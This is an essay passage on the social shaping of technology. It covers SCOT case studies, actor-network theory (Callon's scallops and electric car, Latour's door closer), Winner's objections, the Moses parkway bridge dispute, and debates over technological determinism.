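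### Cars on farms and bicycles on mountains

Users can also reopen a design that manufacturers regard as settled. Ronald Kline and Trevor Pinch showed this in a 1996 study of cars in the rural United States. Farmers used their cars as stationary engines, for example by jacking up a rear wheel and running a belt from it to a machine. Klein and Kleinman report that men made these adaptations because people regarded technical expertise as a male role, while women only operated the adapted cars.

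Kline and Pinch also studied rural people who opposed the car altogether. They argued that the opposition failed as cars became able to cope with country roads and relieved rural isolation, so that the car's advantages became "all too clear cut". Klein and Kleinman found this odd, since constructivists usually hold that advantages are open to interpretation. They wanted to know instead how well organised the opponents were, and what advertising and cheaper cars had contributed. They were right about the inconsistency, but the mistake may lie in assuming that advantages are never clear. The car's advantages may really have been clear to families who lived miles from a town.

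Rosen chose the mountain bike because it reopened questions that the cycle industry had largely settled early in the twentieth century. In the 1970s a group of riders in Marin County, California, raced down Mount Tamalpais on old Schwinn children's bicycles, which were sturdy and easy to find in people's backyards. The frames had a wheelbase of about 44 inches, compared with 38 for a typical racing bicycle, and their tubes leaned further back. This kept the rider's weight over the rear wheel, which helped on fast descents but could make the front wheel lift on climbs. Riders in the logging country of the Northwest needed more control to get over small logs, so designers made steeper, shorter frames for them. By about 1989 the industry had settled on dimensions in between.

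By 1992 several manufacturers were varying frame angles with the size of the rider, and one designer told Rosen that the angles had nothing to do with a bicycle's performance. Rosen treated this as another closure by redefinition, in which a question about terrain became a question about riders' bodies. He wrote that the industry had entirely dismissed the original terms of the dispute, but his own evidence counts against this. That year the manufacturer Scott was still matching its frames to each model's use as well as to the rider, and Schwinn gave its racing and recreational models different angles.

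Rosen concluded that the mountain bike would never stabilise definitively, because manufacturers now made small batches for specialised markets and depended on constant innovation. He had good reason to look beyond the machine itself, since John Finley Scott had built a very similar bicycle in 1953 without changing the industry. But the mountain bike kept most features of the safety bicycle, and much of the dispute Rosen described was over differences of a few degrees and a few inches. The details of a design can therefore remain open after its main features are settled.

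### Unequal groups

In each of these cases some people got the design they wanted and others did not. Klein and Kleinman objected that SCOT attributes the outcome to consensus without explaining how the consensus came about. Like Russell and Winner before them, they thought SCOT gives too little weight to power, since it implicitly assumes that the groups are equal and that all take part. Bijker added to this problem by advising researchers to ask a few participants which groups were relevant, and then to ask those groups in turn. Researchers who do this can easily miss people whom the participants excluded or never noticed.

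Klein and Kleinman's best example is the fluorescent lamp. Households could have saved electricity with the high-efficiency version, but they had no part in the agreement between the manufacturers and the electricity companies, and nobody told them about it. A few large companies can organise more easily than many scattered customers. The manufacturers' dependence on the electricity companies also mattered, since they knew they could not promote lighting successfully without the companies' help.

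Klein and Kleinman proposed that researchers begin with each group's resources and the rules about who may take part in design. Such rules can also prevent closure. In American weapons programmes, for example, so many groups can demand changes that project managers keep adding features.

Explanations of this kind become circular if a historian infers a group's power from its success. A historian of the lamp can avoid this because, before the dispute began, General Electric already controlled about 90 percent of the market for ordinary bulbs through its licences and already relied on the electricity companies. Most of this evidence comes from Bijker himself, but Klein and Kleinman complain that his theory does not use it systematically. The air tyre is harder for them to explain. It was faster and it won, although racing cyclists, engineers and the public all opposed it at first and its supporters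 had no obvious power over any of them.

### After the original groups have gone

Closure explains how a disagreement ended, but a design can last long after everyone who took part in the disagreement has died. Rosen noted that the safety bicycle of the 1890s was still essentially the standard form for racing and touring bicycles a century later. By then few women cycled in long skirts and nobody needed an alternative to the high-wheeler, so an agreement among Victorian cyclists cannot by itself explain why a manufacturer was still building diamond-shaped frames in 1990.

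A technological frame may partly explain why a design becomes fixed, because engineers can teach their theories and testing procedures to the next generation. But frames also change. The electricity companies began to revise theirs within days of the meeting in Cleveland, so a historian would still have to explain why bicycle makers kept theirs for so long.

The diamond frame may have lasted because it is a good way to connect two wheels, a saddle and a pair of pedals, and each generation would choose it again. It may also have lasted because changing it was expensive. Charles Kelly, one of the Marin County riders, thought that mass production of mountain bikes had to wait until late 1982, when the component manufacturers Shimano and SunTour introduced complete sets of parts for them. A firm that wants to build a very different bicycle may have to develop its own parts, while its competitors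 buy theirs ready-made. Economists use the term lock-in when leaving an established technology costs each adopter more than staying with it. If the diamond frame was locked in, it could outlast both the groups that settled on it and any advantage it once had over its rivals.

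## Actor-network theory and the agency of things

SCOT does not easily explain why a design lasts after the people who agreed on it have gone. In the 1980s Michel Callon and Bruno Latour, sociologists at the École des Mines in Paris, and the British sociologist John Law developed actor-network theory (ANT), which offers an explanation. ANT describes people and things in the same terms, as parts of networks that hold together or fail. On this view, the diamond frame might last because factories, spare parts and mechanics have come to depend on it.

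In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, Callon (1986) argued that sociologists of science were inconsistent, because they refused to take scientists' claims about nature for granted but relied on their own claims about classes, interests and norms. "For them Nature is uncertain but Society is not," he wrote. He saw no reason to treat society as more certain, since sociologists argue about classes and norms at least as persistently as scientists argue about neutrinos. He therefore extended Bloor's symmetry principle, which requires the same kinds of cause for true and false beliefs, into a "generalised symmetry", which requires the observer to describe natural and social matters in a single vocabulary.

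Actor-network theory therefore treats society as something to explain. Pinch and Bijker began with groups, such as young men and women, and used the meanings these groups gave the high-wheeler to explain what happened to it. Callon thought groups and their interests can change along with the technology, so a researcher cannot treat them as fixed. Law (1991), in *A Sociology of Monsters*, wrote that "the social is not purely social at all", because it would not hold together without machines, texts and buildings. Latour later doubted whether any relations are distinctive enough to be called social.

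In Law's collection, Latour also called domination "an effect not a cause". This challenges critics such as Russell, who wanted sociologists to begin with power. On Latour's view, a historian should ask what an employer's power consists of, and the answer might include locks, clocks and contracts as well as people. The question is useful, but researchers can pursue it without noticing who loses. Law admitted that much of the best work in STS was "more or less blind" to inequalities of class, race and gender.

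### Scallops and fishermen

Callon's 1986 study concerns an attempt to save the scallops of Saint-Brieuc Bay in Brittany. At nearby Brest, starfish, hard winters and year-round dredging had nearly wiped out the stock. The decline at Saint-Brieuc was slower, partly because the fishermen there stayed ashore for half the year. The bay's scallops lose their coral, the orange roe, in spring and summer, and the fishermen believed customers preferred scallops with coral. Three French marine biologists had seen a possible remedy in Japan, where scallop larvae anchored themselves to collectors hung in the sea, grew in safety, and then spent two or three years on the sea bed before the harvest.

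Callon used the word "translation" for the process by which some actors define what others are and want, and get them to act accordingly. He divided it into four "moments", which can overlap.

The first is problematisation. At a conference in Brest in 1972, the biologists asked whether the local species, *Pecten maximus*, also anchors. They argued that fishermen needed the answer to secure a long-term living, their colleagues to gain knowledge, and the scallops themselves to survive. Callon called the research programme an "obligatory passage point" because the others could supposedly reach their goals only through it.

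The next step is interessement, which means putting something between an ally and whatever might draw it away. The biologists shielded the larvae with lines of fine-netted bags that let water through but kept starfish out. They held meetings with the fishermen's representatives and showed them graphs of the falling stock. They told their colleagues, in articles and at conferences, how little anyone knew about scallops.

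In enrolment, the others accept the roles offered to them. The biologists found that larvae anchored better where tidal currents were weak and within five metres of the sea floor. Scallops grew more slowly on collectors of straw or broom, which were too dense for water to circulate well. Colleagues accepted the results provided the biologists acknowledged earlier work. The fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion.

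Mobilisation is the moment when a few come to represent many. About a hundred anchored larvae stood for all the scallops in the bay, just as a few delegates stood for all the fishermen. Callon compared counting larvae to counting votes. The biologists plotted their counts on graphs, which they could take to a lecture hall in Brest. By November 1974 they were speaking there for the scallops, the fishermen and the specialists.

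The alliance then collapsed. In later years the collectors stayed empty, and one Christmas Eve fishermen dredged the protected area where the young scallops from the first successful experiment were growing. Callon described both events as "dissidence", because in each case the larger group did not follow its representatives.

The common vocabulary is useful here because the project needed both larvae that anchored and fishermen who waited. A sociologist who studied only the fishermen's interests would have missed half of the reason it failed. But the vocabulary also hides a difference that the biologists could not ignore. Unlike larvae, fishermen can understand a plan, agree to it and break their word. According to Callon, the biologists responded by changing the collectors for the scallops and starting a large information campaign for the fishermen. Anyone who wants to know what they should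 have done next needs this distinction, even if it is unnecessary for telling the story.

### The French electric car

Callon's second case shows more clearly what ANT adds to explaining technology. In the early 1970s engineers at Électricité de France (EDF), the state electricity company, planned an electric car called the VEL. Callon stressed in *Society in the Making* (1987) that they also planned a society to go with it. They expected protest movements to turn people against the petrol car and its role as a status symbol, so that users would accept a plain vehicle with modest performance. Improved lead batteries would first power public transport. Fuel cells would then open the much larger market for private cars, with speeds of up to 90 kilometres an hour. The electrical firm CGE would develop the motor and batteries, while Renault, which hoped to be Europe's largest car maker, would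 only assemble the chassis and make the bodies.

For about three years nobody contradicted EDF. Renault knew little about electrochemistry, so it hired specialised laboratories, which at first confirmed EDF's optimistic forecasts. The rise in oil prices also seemed to favour the VEL. But the fuel cells needed a catalyst cheaper than platinum. The cheaper catalysts quickly became contaminated and made the cells unusable, and the mass market for the car disappeared.

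Callon explained the collapse through a concept he called simplification. EDF's engineers had treated a fuel cell as a single dependable part, just as they had treated a town as a council that wanted clean transport. Each part stood for a network of its own and could play its role only while that network held together. When the catalysts failed, the fuel cell became a set of separate problems again, involving hydrogen, electrolytes, rival experts and the price of precious metals.

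A strict follower of SCOT would have to explain how engineers came to agree that the cells did not work. Callon could also say that the catalysts became contaminated and that this mattered. Brey noted in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* that ANT's supporters freely credit technologies with properties and effects. ANT therefore avoids the difficulty Pinch and Bijker created by ruling out a machine's working as an explanation of its success.

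But Callon also describes obstacles other than the catalysts. Renault's engineers argued that the zinc-air battery, another of EDF's proposed power sources, would need a national network of service stations to change the electrolyte, in competition with the oil companies. The protest movements had quietened, a recession was approaching, and manufacturers could reduce the pollution from petrol cars. EDF's plan for public transport relied on lead batteries, not fuel cells. The contaminated catalysts explain why EDF lost the mass market when it did, but a better catalyst would not have removed the other obstacles.

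Callon also suggested that sociologists could use engineers' projects to test theories of society, because engineers who misjudge society lose money. His own account of the VEL undermines this suggestion. EDF's picture of France resembled that of the sociologist Alain Touraine, who thought that new social movements were replacing the old class struggle. Renault's resembled that of Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that people use goods such as cars to mark their status. If the VEL failed because its catalysts became contaminated, its failure is weak evidence that the French still wanted cars as status symbols. Callon conceded much of this when he wrote that Bourdieu was right only by "pure luck", since the discovery of a cheap catalyst might have vindicated Touraine.

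### Delegation and scripts

Things can also affect people when they work as intended. Latour's best-known illustration, from a chapter in Bijker and Law's 1992 collection, is the door closer. People who pass through a door in winter often leave it open. The building's owner could try to train every visitor, or pay a porter and have only one person to discipline. Or the owner could fit a hydraulic closer, which stores some of the force each visitor uses to open the door and then shuts it gently. Latour called this transfer of a task from people to a thing delegation. It changes the task, because a closer with a stiff piston makes the door hard to open for small children and frail old people, for whom a porter could have held it.

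Madeleine Akrich, a colleague of Callon and Latour, used the term "script" for the expectations that designers build into an object about who will use it, how and where. Building them in is called inscription. In an example Callon took from a study he had written with Akrich and Latour, the designers of a solar lighting kit had to decide whether to make it repairable by users or seal it against amateurs. If they seal it, they make users wait for a technician. A script can therefore put some people at a disadvantage without anyone giving them an order.

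Steve Woolgar described a similar case in Law's collection, although he belonged to a different school and treated machines as texts that people read. He worked for a time at a computer manufacturer that was testing a new model on inexperienced users. Labels inside the machine warned that breaking a seal would void the warranty and told anyone in doubt to ring the company's helpline. In one trial the testers asked a woman named Ruth to connect a printer. She could not find the right socket and said that she must be "extremely thick", an interpretation that fitted what the company expected of novices. The testers eventually discovered that they had given her a lead for an older model, whose plug would not fit however anyone interpreted the instructions.

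Latour's claim that things act is harmless if "act" means only that they affect what people do. A door closer does that, as does a rock blocking a road. The claim becomes misleading if it suggests that the closer has purposes or can take responsibility. If an old man cannot open the door, he can reasonably complain to the person who chose the closer or refuses to adjust it.

### The exchange of 1992

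Harry Collins and another British sociologist, Steven Yearley, attacked ANT in a 1992 essay, *Epistemological Chicken*. The title refers to the game in which children run across a road in front of traffic and the last to go wins. Collins and Yearley thought sociologists of science had been competing in a similar way to see who could doubt the most. Callon and Latour seemed to have won by doubting even the division between people and things, but Collins and Yearley thought this apparently radical step led back to a very traditional position.

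Collins and Yearley reasoned that anyone who uses the behaviour of scallops in an explanation must first know how the scallops behaved. Marine biologists are the recognised experts on that, so a sociologist must either take their word or become a marine biologist. The same is true of machines, where the experts are engineers. Sociologists had gained their independence by refusing to let scientists settle what caused scientists' beliefs. Collins and Yearley argued that sociologists who count scallops and door closers as actors give that authority back to scientists and engineers. They preferred to be sceptical about nature and to rely on society, the subject that sociologists know.

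Callon and Latour replied that their critics, Collins and Yearley, had assumed a single scale with nature at one end and society at the other, so that whatever society did not explain, nature had to. They rejected this scale and argued that the division between nature and society results from the work of scientists and engineers, and that the researcher should describe how people produce it. They therefore denied that they had accepted the scientists' account of things. They meant to trace how people attribute agency to one thing or another, and how such attributions succeed or fail. They also objected that Collins and Yearley gave society a privilege that they denied to nature.

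Callon's 1986 paper supports part of the criticism. He wrote that the Japanese and French scallops belong to different species, and he treated the biologists' statement as incontestable because nobody had contradicted it. He was more careful about the later failures, presenting the explanations involving currents, predators and water temperature as the biologists' interpretation. But a researcher does not always need an expert, since anybody who lifts a collector out of the water can see that it is empty.

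A sociologist can also rely on experts without accepting everything they say. The electrochemists first supported EDF's forecasts, so a sociologist who deferred to them would have predicted success. EDF later recognised that the VEL needed other batteries, although it had good reason to defend its fuel cells. This is good evidence that the problem was real, and a sociologist can judge that evidence without being able to repeat the chemistry. Collins and Yearley were right that ANT's explanations depend on technical knowledge, but this is a serious objection only for someone who wants sociology to do without such knowledge.

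Callon and Latour's reply creates a different problem. If they only describe how people attribute agency, they can report that EDF and Renault blamed the catalysts, but they cannot say that the catalysts helped cause the failure. Yet Callon did say this, and added that a cheap substitute might have changed the result. He needed a claim about the catalysts as well as the engineers' opinions of them. ANT is more useful as an explanation of technology if its supporters accept such claims and the need to check them.

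### Irreversibility and autonomy

In his chapter for *A Sociology of Monsters*, Callon asked why some arrangements last. He defined the irreversibility of a translation by how far it is impossible to return to the point where it was only one option among others, and how far it determines the translations that follow. An arrangement might be very hard to undo and yet leave people free to build many different things on it.

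In Callon's account, an arrangement becomes harder to change as its parts come to depend on one another. A skilled machinist cannot work without his machine, and the machine's development depends on engineers with particular training. Anyone who wants to change one part must then change many others, undoing the existing links before making new ones. Standards strengthen this effect. Once manufacturers agree on the shape of a plug, new devices have to fit it, which rules out some designs and makes later choices more predictable. The parts also become easier to measure and price, so people can calculate what a change would cost. Callon cited the economists Paul David and Brian Arthur, whose work on lock-in concerns similar obstacles to change.

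Callon wrote that, at the extreme, actors lose all choice because their position in the network determines what they do. This resembles the autonomous-technology thesis and Winner's technological imperative. Callon remarked that after the Chernobyl accident, talk of technology as an uncontrolled force, which he associated with Ellul and Winner, gained ground over talk of technology as a tool. He treated this as a change in where people stop when they look for who or what is responsible. They may stop at the power station or go on to the officials and companies behind it.

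That explains how people talk about autonomy, but Callon's account of irreversibility also describes conditions under which people actually lose the ability to choose. Unlike Ellul, who wrote about technique as a whole, Callon applied his claim to particular networks, which become rigid through a history that a researcher can trace. He held that every translation remains reversible in principle and that markets and industries that look solid sometimes collapse. He also gave no reason to expect every society to pass through the same sequence of techniques.

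Callon nevertheless kept much of what determinists had noticed. He wrote that the "unilinear model of technological change is not always wrong", and that a sufficiently rigid network develops regularly according to a few simple laws. On this view, determinism fairly describes some technologies at some times. This is more plausible than either Ellul's general claim or a general denial, but it is useful only if researchers can tell how rigid a network is before they know what became of it. Callon said that irreversibility can be measured only when somebody tests it. For three years hardly anyone tested EDF's plan, and even Renault behaved as if the electric car was on its way. A historian who only counted the organisations in the project would have greatly overestimated how hard it was to stop.

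Hardened networks can also become parts of larger ones, a process Callon called punctualisation. People come to treat a whole industry, such as microcomputer manufacturing, as a single dependable component. If enough industries in a society became rigid and relied on one another in this way, their combined development might be nearly as hard to redirect as Ellul supposed, even though each had begun with choices that could have gone differently. ANT does not rule this out. Callon did not estimate how much of modern technology is in this state, and studies of single projects, such as a scallop fishery or an electric car, cannot show how much is.

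## How determinism became a charge, and Winner's objections to constructivism

Callon thought that determinism fairly described some technologies at some times, but this was an unusual thing to write in his field. Most STS scholars came to use "technological determinism" as the name of an error. Clive Lawson remarked that one of the few points of agreement in the recent literature was that determinism must be wrong. According to Shaw Garlock, in *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society*, Winner observed in 2001 that scholars were working hard to discredit it, and that talk of inevitability was no longer fashionable in universities.

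For *On Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe used Google Scholar to search three leading journals (*Science, Technology & Human Values*, *Social Studies of Science* and *Technology and Culture*) for the phrase "technological determinism". He reviewed the twenty highest-ranked results from each and found that scholars used the phrase mainly to dismiss certain theoretical and empirical claims.

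This is good evidence of how prominent writers in the field used the phrase, but it does not show how many of them held determinist views. A historian who thought technology largely followed its own logic, but wrote about "momentum" or "progress", might never appear in such a search. Dafoe was also arguing that scholars should apply the term to any claim that gives more weight to technology's autonomy and social effects, and he went on to defend some of those claims with an argument from scale and competition.

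The media historian John Durham Peters, in *You Mean My Whole Fallacy Is Wrong* (2017), counted determinism among the many academic insults, many ending in "-ism", for doctrines that nobody admits to holding. He thought the charge often silences people, and quoted Geoffrey Winthrop-Young's remark that calling someone a technodeterminist is a bit like saying that he enjoys strangling puppies, since nobody sees any need to discuss the matter further. Peters worried particularly about the charge's effect on his own field, because media scholars try to show that ways of storing and transmitting information matter. He also thought that explaining the world through a single variable can be very illuminating, and that single-mindedness was essential to the work of Marx and Freud.

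That is a good reason to let people pursue determinist hypotheses, but not to believe them. Single-minded work is most useful when somebody else checks it, as critics of determinism have often done. The charge of determinism does harm when critics make it instead of checking the work. Peters quoted the historian Jill Lepore, who called it a "pernicious fallacy" to believe that technology drives change when people drive technology. But both can be true, as when investors build a railway for their own reasons and it then ruins the towns it bypasses.

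### Who held the view

Hardly anyone accepted the label of determinist. Weinberger (2015), in *Technology affects us*, was willing to accept a moderate form of it. He had never met anyone who believed that technology affects all people in the same way, "as a falling safe would". Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, doubted that strict determinists existed outside the popular media. He thought critics had mislabelled Ellul and Winner, who held that technology escapes control largely because societies judge it by efficiency and profit, and leave the judging to experts, firms and markets. Heilbroner, who was also often called a determinist, wrote in 1994 that people should say "machines make history" only while keeping in mind the socioeconomic meaning of "history".

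The anthropologist Leslie White defended the strong claim about technology's effects, but he was only one opponent. Constructivists also had an unstated assumption to criticize. Historians of technology relied on it when they wrote almost entirely about successful machines, though they would never have defended it. Pinch and Bijker were right to object to this habit, but correcting it did not refute Heilbroner's more modest claims about the rough order of inventions and the force of technical change under capitalism. Because the habit and the claims were both called determinism, readers could easily suppose that constructivists had discredited both.

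Outside universities, determinism had plenty of supporters. In *Technological Determinism is Dead; Long Live Technological Determinism* (2008), Sally Wyatt argued that her colleagues had spent twenty-five years rejecting it without understanding why it survived. She distinguished four kinds. People use justificatory determinism to defend a decision, as when an employer tells staff that new software makes redundancies unavoidable. Descriptive determinism is the view that technology develops independently of society and then changes it, which is what scholars usually have in mind when they reject determinism. In methodological determinism, a researcher starts from the technology available to a society or a firm and works outwards. Normative determinism is a condition in which nobody is politically accountable any longer for the course technology takes.

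Wyatt's distinctions are useful because evidence against one kind of determinism may not count against another. The history of the bicycle counts against descriptive determinism, at least for bicycles. It does not show that researchers should never start from the technology, because that depends on whether they learn anything by doing so. Nor does it show that the employer is wrong about the software, which somebody would have to check against the firm's accounts and what its competitors were doing.

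### Winner's four objections

Winner's 1993 paper began as a presidential address to the Society for Philosophy and Technology. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, he praised sociologists for their empirical rigour and for questioning the division between the social and the technical. But he thought the box they had opened was "still a remarkably hollow one". In 1997 the philosopher of technology Brey sorted Winner's complaints into four groups and examined what constructivists had done about each.

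Winner's first complaint was that constructivists explain how people came to choose a technology but almost ignore how it then affects them. Brey regarded this as a limit on what constructivists study rather than a flaw in their method, since they aimed to explain technical change. That view is too generous, because the effects of one technology are often among the causes of the next. For example, once cars had changed where people lived and shopped, more people needed cars.

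By 1997 constructivists had begun to write about the effects of technology, as Akrich and Latour did in their work on scripts. Bijker had defined a technology's social impact as a change in a group's technological frame, such as the new theory of lighting that electricity companies adopted after the fluorescent lamp appeared. He even accepted that, once people have invested enough in an artefact, it may, "naively spoken", determine social development.

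His definition is too narrow, however. A pollutant can make people ill for years before anyone connects the illness with it, and may change nobody's frame in that time. Brey saw the same difficulty with unintended effects in general. Researchers who hold that a technology's effects come from social choices have trouble describing an effect that nobody chose or noticed. Akrich and Latour can describe one, because they allow things to have effects of their own. Winner's objection therefore still applies to strict SCOT, but much less to ANT.

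Winner also complained that constructivists study the groups that helped shape a technology and overlook people who were affected by it but had no say. Eduardo Aibar, defending SCOT, replied that researchers can study the technological frames of excluded groups as well as influential ones. Brey added that an object's script can reveal whom its designers left out. Kline and Pinch's work on farmers and their cars also included people the manufacturers had not consulted.

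SCOT, then, lets a researcher include such groups, but she still has to find them. People who had no part in a dispute seldom appear in its records, and the surest way to identify them is to ask whom the technology affected. A researcher who declines to say what effects a technology really has cannot easily do this. Aibar's reply is therefore adequate only if constructivists also answer the objection about consequences.

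Winner also thought that the visible bargaining between groups conceals deeper causes, including long-standing cultural habits and the autonomous properties of technology he had described in his 1977 book. Brey thought this was the only one of the four objections that challenged constructivist explanations on methodological grounds. Pinch and Bijker had always meant to connect groups to the wider society, and by 1997 Rosen, Bijker and others had published studies that did. These researchers typically treated large-scale conditions, such as a society's distribution of power, as values and goals within each group's frame.

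This works for conditions that affect what people want, but less well for pressures they face whatever they want. A factory owner, his workers and his customers may all dislike a new machine, but he will still have to buy it if his rivals use it to undercut him. Researchers who study what the machine means to each group will miss this pressure unless they also look at the market. Winner's objection still holds here, although he mostly identified a gap and did not fill it.

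His last complaint was that constructivists refuse to judge, which in his view "amounts to a political stance" that leaves existing injustices alone. Mark Elam answered him in 1994 with "Anti Anticonstructivism or Laying the Fears of a Langdon Winner to Rest", published in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*. The title recalls the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's lecture "Anti Anti-Relativism", which attacked the fear of relativism without defending relativism. A similar defence of constructivism can show that it is harmless, but Winner also wanted it to help people decide which technologies to accept.

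Bijker answered more directly in 1995, arguing that constructivists do political work when they show that "things could have been otherwise", because citizens then learn that they can influence technology. He admitted that powerful groups could use the same knowledge. Brey found this worry justified. Sheila Jasanoff had described cases in which powerful actors used constructivist studies for their own ends, and Brian Martin had found little evidence that such studies helped anyone else.

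Brey proposed that researchers side with the weaker group and present its view of a technology as the technology's "actual character", even if they thought this view was only one more construction. This is a poor solution. A community that fears a chemical plant needs to know whether the plant is dangerous, and a researcher who would call it dangerous either way is no help. The company could also hire a researcher to call it safe. Winner was right that people need claims about a technology's effects that they have reason to believe in order to judge it, and that strict symmetry does not allow researchers to supply them. But a scholar can use constructivist history and still make judgements, as the philosopher Andrew Feenberg did.

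### The parkway bridges

The dispute over judgement also concerned Winner's best-known example. Robert Moses directed the building of roads, parks and bridges around New York from the 1920s onwards. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner wrote that about two hundred overpasses on Long Island were low because Moses wanted to keep buses off his parkways. Poor and black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, would then be unable to reach places such as Jones Beach.

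Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, *The Power Broker* (1974). Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced it to two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, told Caro that Moses had instructed him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, remembered noticing how low one bridge looked and measuring the next at eleven feet at the kerb, where he had expected fourteen. Joerges found no earlier source for Moses's intention, and the interviews took place almost half a century after construction began.

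Joerges also found that the story omitted other routes to the beaches. A railway had served Long Island since 1877, and ordinary roads ran beside and across the parkways, so nobody had to pass under the bridges. Parkways throughout the United States excluded buses and trucks anyway, with one apparent exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Engineers told Joerges that raising the bridges would have been very expensive and, with other routes available, hardly worth it. Moses had, however, vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach, and Joerges called him an "undemocratic scoundrel" who had done worse things than build low bridges.

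Steve Woolgar had criticised the example on different grounds in 1991, objecting that Winner treated one contestable account of what the bridges did as the definitive one. In *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, Woolgar and Cooper (1999) applied the same reasoning to Joerges. They warned against concluding that he had cleared Moses, because nobody had established what Moses intended. They compared the story to an urban legend, which people keep telling even though nobody can settle whether it is true.

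In *Scams Cannot be Busted*, Joerges replied that he had never claimed to give the definitive version. He said he had wanted to question Winner's view of artefacts in general and to warn teachers to be careful with parables. His denial is hard to reconcile with the abstract of his first article, which says that the story "turns out to be counterfactual". James (2015) reported on a mailing list for historians of computing that readers of the exchange also disagreed about what Woolgar and Cooper had achieved. Some thought they had abandoned the researcher's duty to resolve a question or keep quiet about it, while others thought they had usefully shown how rarely a historian finds conclusive evidence.

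They were right that two late interviews cannot settle what Moses wanted, but they were too quick to assume that nobody could settle the question. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, later compared the clearances of twenty original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of twenty on other parkways of the time. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that the clearances on Moses's parkway were substantially lower. Braverman (2017), in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*, concluded from Campanella's work that Caro was probably right.

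Campanella's comparison counters part of Joerges's case. If parkways in general excluded buses, the exclusion cannot explain why Moses's bridges were lower than those on other parkways. Moses may also have had a reason to build low even where a rule already kept buses out, since a later government could repeal a rule much more easily than raise two hundred bridges. However, the measurements do not establish his motive. Joerges noted that Moses fitted each bridge to its natural setting, and appearance or cost might account for some of the difference in height.

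The effect Winner described is also much less certain than the bridges' unusually low height. People without cars could have used the railway, if they could afford it. Moses wrote in 1951 that an 80-cent one-way fare was keeping low-income families away from the beaches. Joerges pointed out that few poor black people seemed to visit Jones Beach even after many more of them had cars. The bridges may have contributed to segregation, but nobody has shown how much they added to the effects of fares, customs and Moses's other policies.

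Some constructivists concluded more generally that a thing has political effects only through what people say about it. Brey attributes such a view to Bryan Pfaffenberger, who argued against Winner that the "symbolic discourses" around an artefact compel people to use it in a certain way. Joerges came close to this view when he wrote that the power of built things does not lie in their form. The bridges are a poor example for that conclusion, because a tall bus would still have hit them if New York had allowed buses on the parkways. Latour (2022) remarked that trucks and buses still ram into the bridges regularly.

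The weakness of the bridge example also does little damage to Winner's essay as a whole. James pointed out that only three of its paragraphs concern the bridges. He thought Winner had a stronger case in nuclear power, on the argument that it needs a central government capable of authoritarian policing. That claim needs qualifying too, because many democracies have run nuclear power stations for decades. It is plausible, though, that handling plutonium requires guards and some secrecy under any government.

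The bridges matter even less as evidence about determinism. Winner says a powerful man chose their design to serve a social purpose, which is why MacKenzie and Wajcman could reprint the essay in their reader against determinism. If the story is true, it shows that people shape technology, which then limits what other people can do. Disproving it would remove one example of deliberate discrimination by design, but would not help settle whether technology develops by its own logic.

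### Whether belief in inevitability does harm

Many scholars who reject determinism do so partly because they think it is bad for democracy. Wyatt objected that it leaves no room for choice and absolves people of responsibility for the technologies they make and use. Dotson developed this objection by describing what he called a governing mentality, a set of half-conscious assumptions that affects which decisions people consider. If citizens believe that technology advances by itself, they will expect the government only to help them adapt. Officials who share the belief will do only that, and technologies will then come to govern people's lives, which seems to confirm that nobody could have decided otherwise.

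Dotson's historical example was American farming. Drawing on work by Hamilton (2014), he argued that the word "agribusiness" helped mid-twentieth-century officials present centralised, industrial agriculture as the next stage of development. He thought this contributed to subsidies for corporations and made people less likely to consider the disadvantages.

Hess (2015), in *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, agreed that such beliefs matter but denied that they explain enough. He wanted researchers to ask who spreads a belief and what else blocks change. In his account, large corporations and conservative donors in the United States had paid for think tanks and public relations firms that promoted deregulation, and candidates needed wealthy backers before they could face the voters. People who want cleaner energy might know that other technologies are possible and still lose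 to fossil-fuel companies. Hess therefore thought social movements needed allies with power of their own, such as small businesses, trade unions and technology firms.

Hess's criticism is persuasive, partly because Dotson offered no way to separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the interests that promoted it. A farm lobby with enough money might have won its subsidies whatever the public believed about progress. Some determinist beliefs also probably do not discourage action, since someone who expects a technology to have large effects has a reason to regulate it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* recounts that the American senator Bernie Sanders called a 2025 video lecture "AI could wipe out the working class", and people who give such warnings usually want something done. Dotson's argument applies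 mainly to the belief that nobody can alter a technology's course.

Even if that belief does all the harm Dotson described, it might be true, just as a prognosis may be accurate even if it makes a patient lose heart. Dotson separately argued against the idea that people must build whatever they can, pointing out that many promising technologies have failed. Those failures refute the claim that every feasible invention will succeed, but a determinist can accept them and still maintain that the most useful or competitive technologies eventually spread.

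Some of Dotson's examples suggest that people are not simply mistaken when they feel they have no choice. Students take drugs meant for attention disorders because they believe they are competing with others who might take them. Many Americans need a car because of how their towns are built. These pressures remain even if the student or the driver stops believing that technology is inevitable. Dotson recognised that people are unlikely to make large changes until they think technology is under human control, and that they are unlikely to think so while they live with these pressures. To help them, a researcher has to find out which constraints are real and who could remove them, because they cannot learn this from a general assurance that things could have been otherwise.

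Rejecting determinism also does not commit anyone to democratic control of technology. Dotson's other target was "permissionless innovation", a phrase he traced to Vinton Cerf of Google. Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, took up the phrase and argued that governments should allow experiments with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm. He thought that nobody can predict what inventors will come up with, and saw this as a reason for governments to leave them alone. He did not claim that technology follows a fixed course.

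## Small-scale design disputes and long-run technological change

Bijker's hope that case histories would encourage citizens to influence technology rests on an argument which constructivists seldom set out in full:

1. When people settled on the designs that historians have studied, they could have settled on others.
2. Social groups made those choices, and technical merit alone did not decide the matter for them.
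3. Therefore technological development is not autonomous.

The case studies support both premises reasonably well, but the conclusion does not follow. The premises are about particular designs, while the conclusion is about long-run development as a whole. Each choice can be open and the overall pattern may still hardly vary. For example, a baker may charge whatever he likes for a loaf, but bakers who charge far more than their neighbours lose customers, and those who charge less than the flour costs go out of business. Someone who interviewed every baker in a town would hear about real decisions and could still predict the price of bread fairly well.

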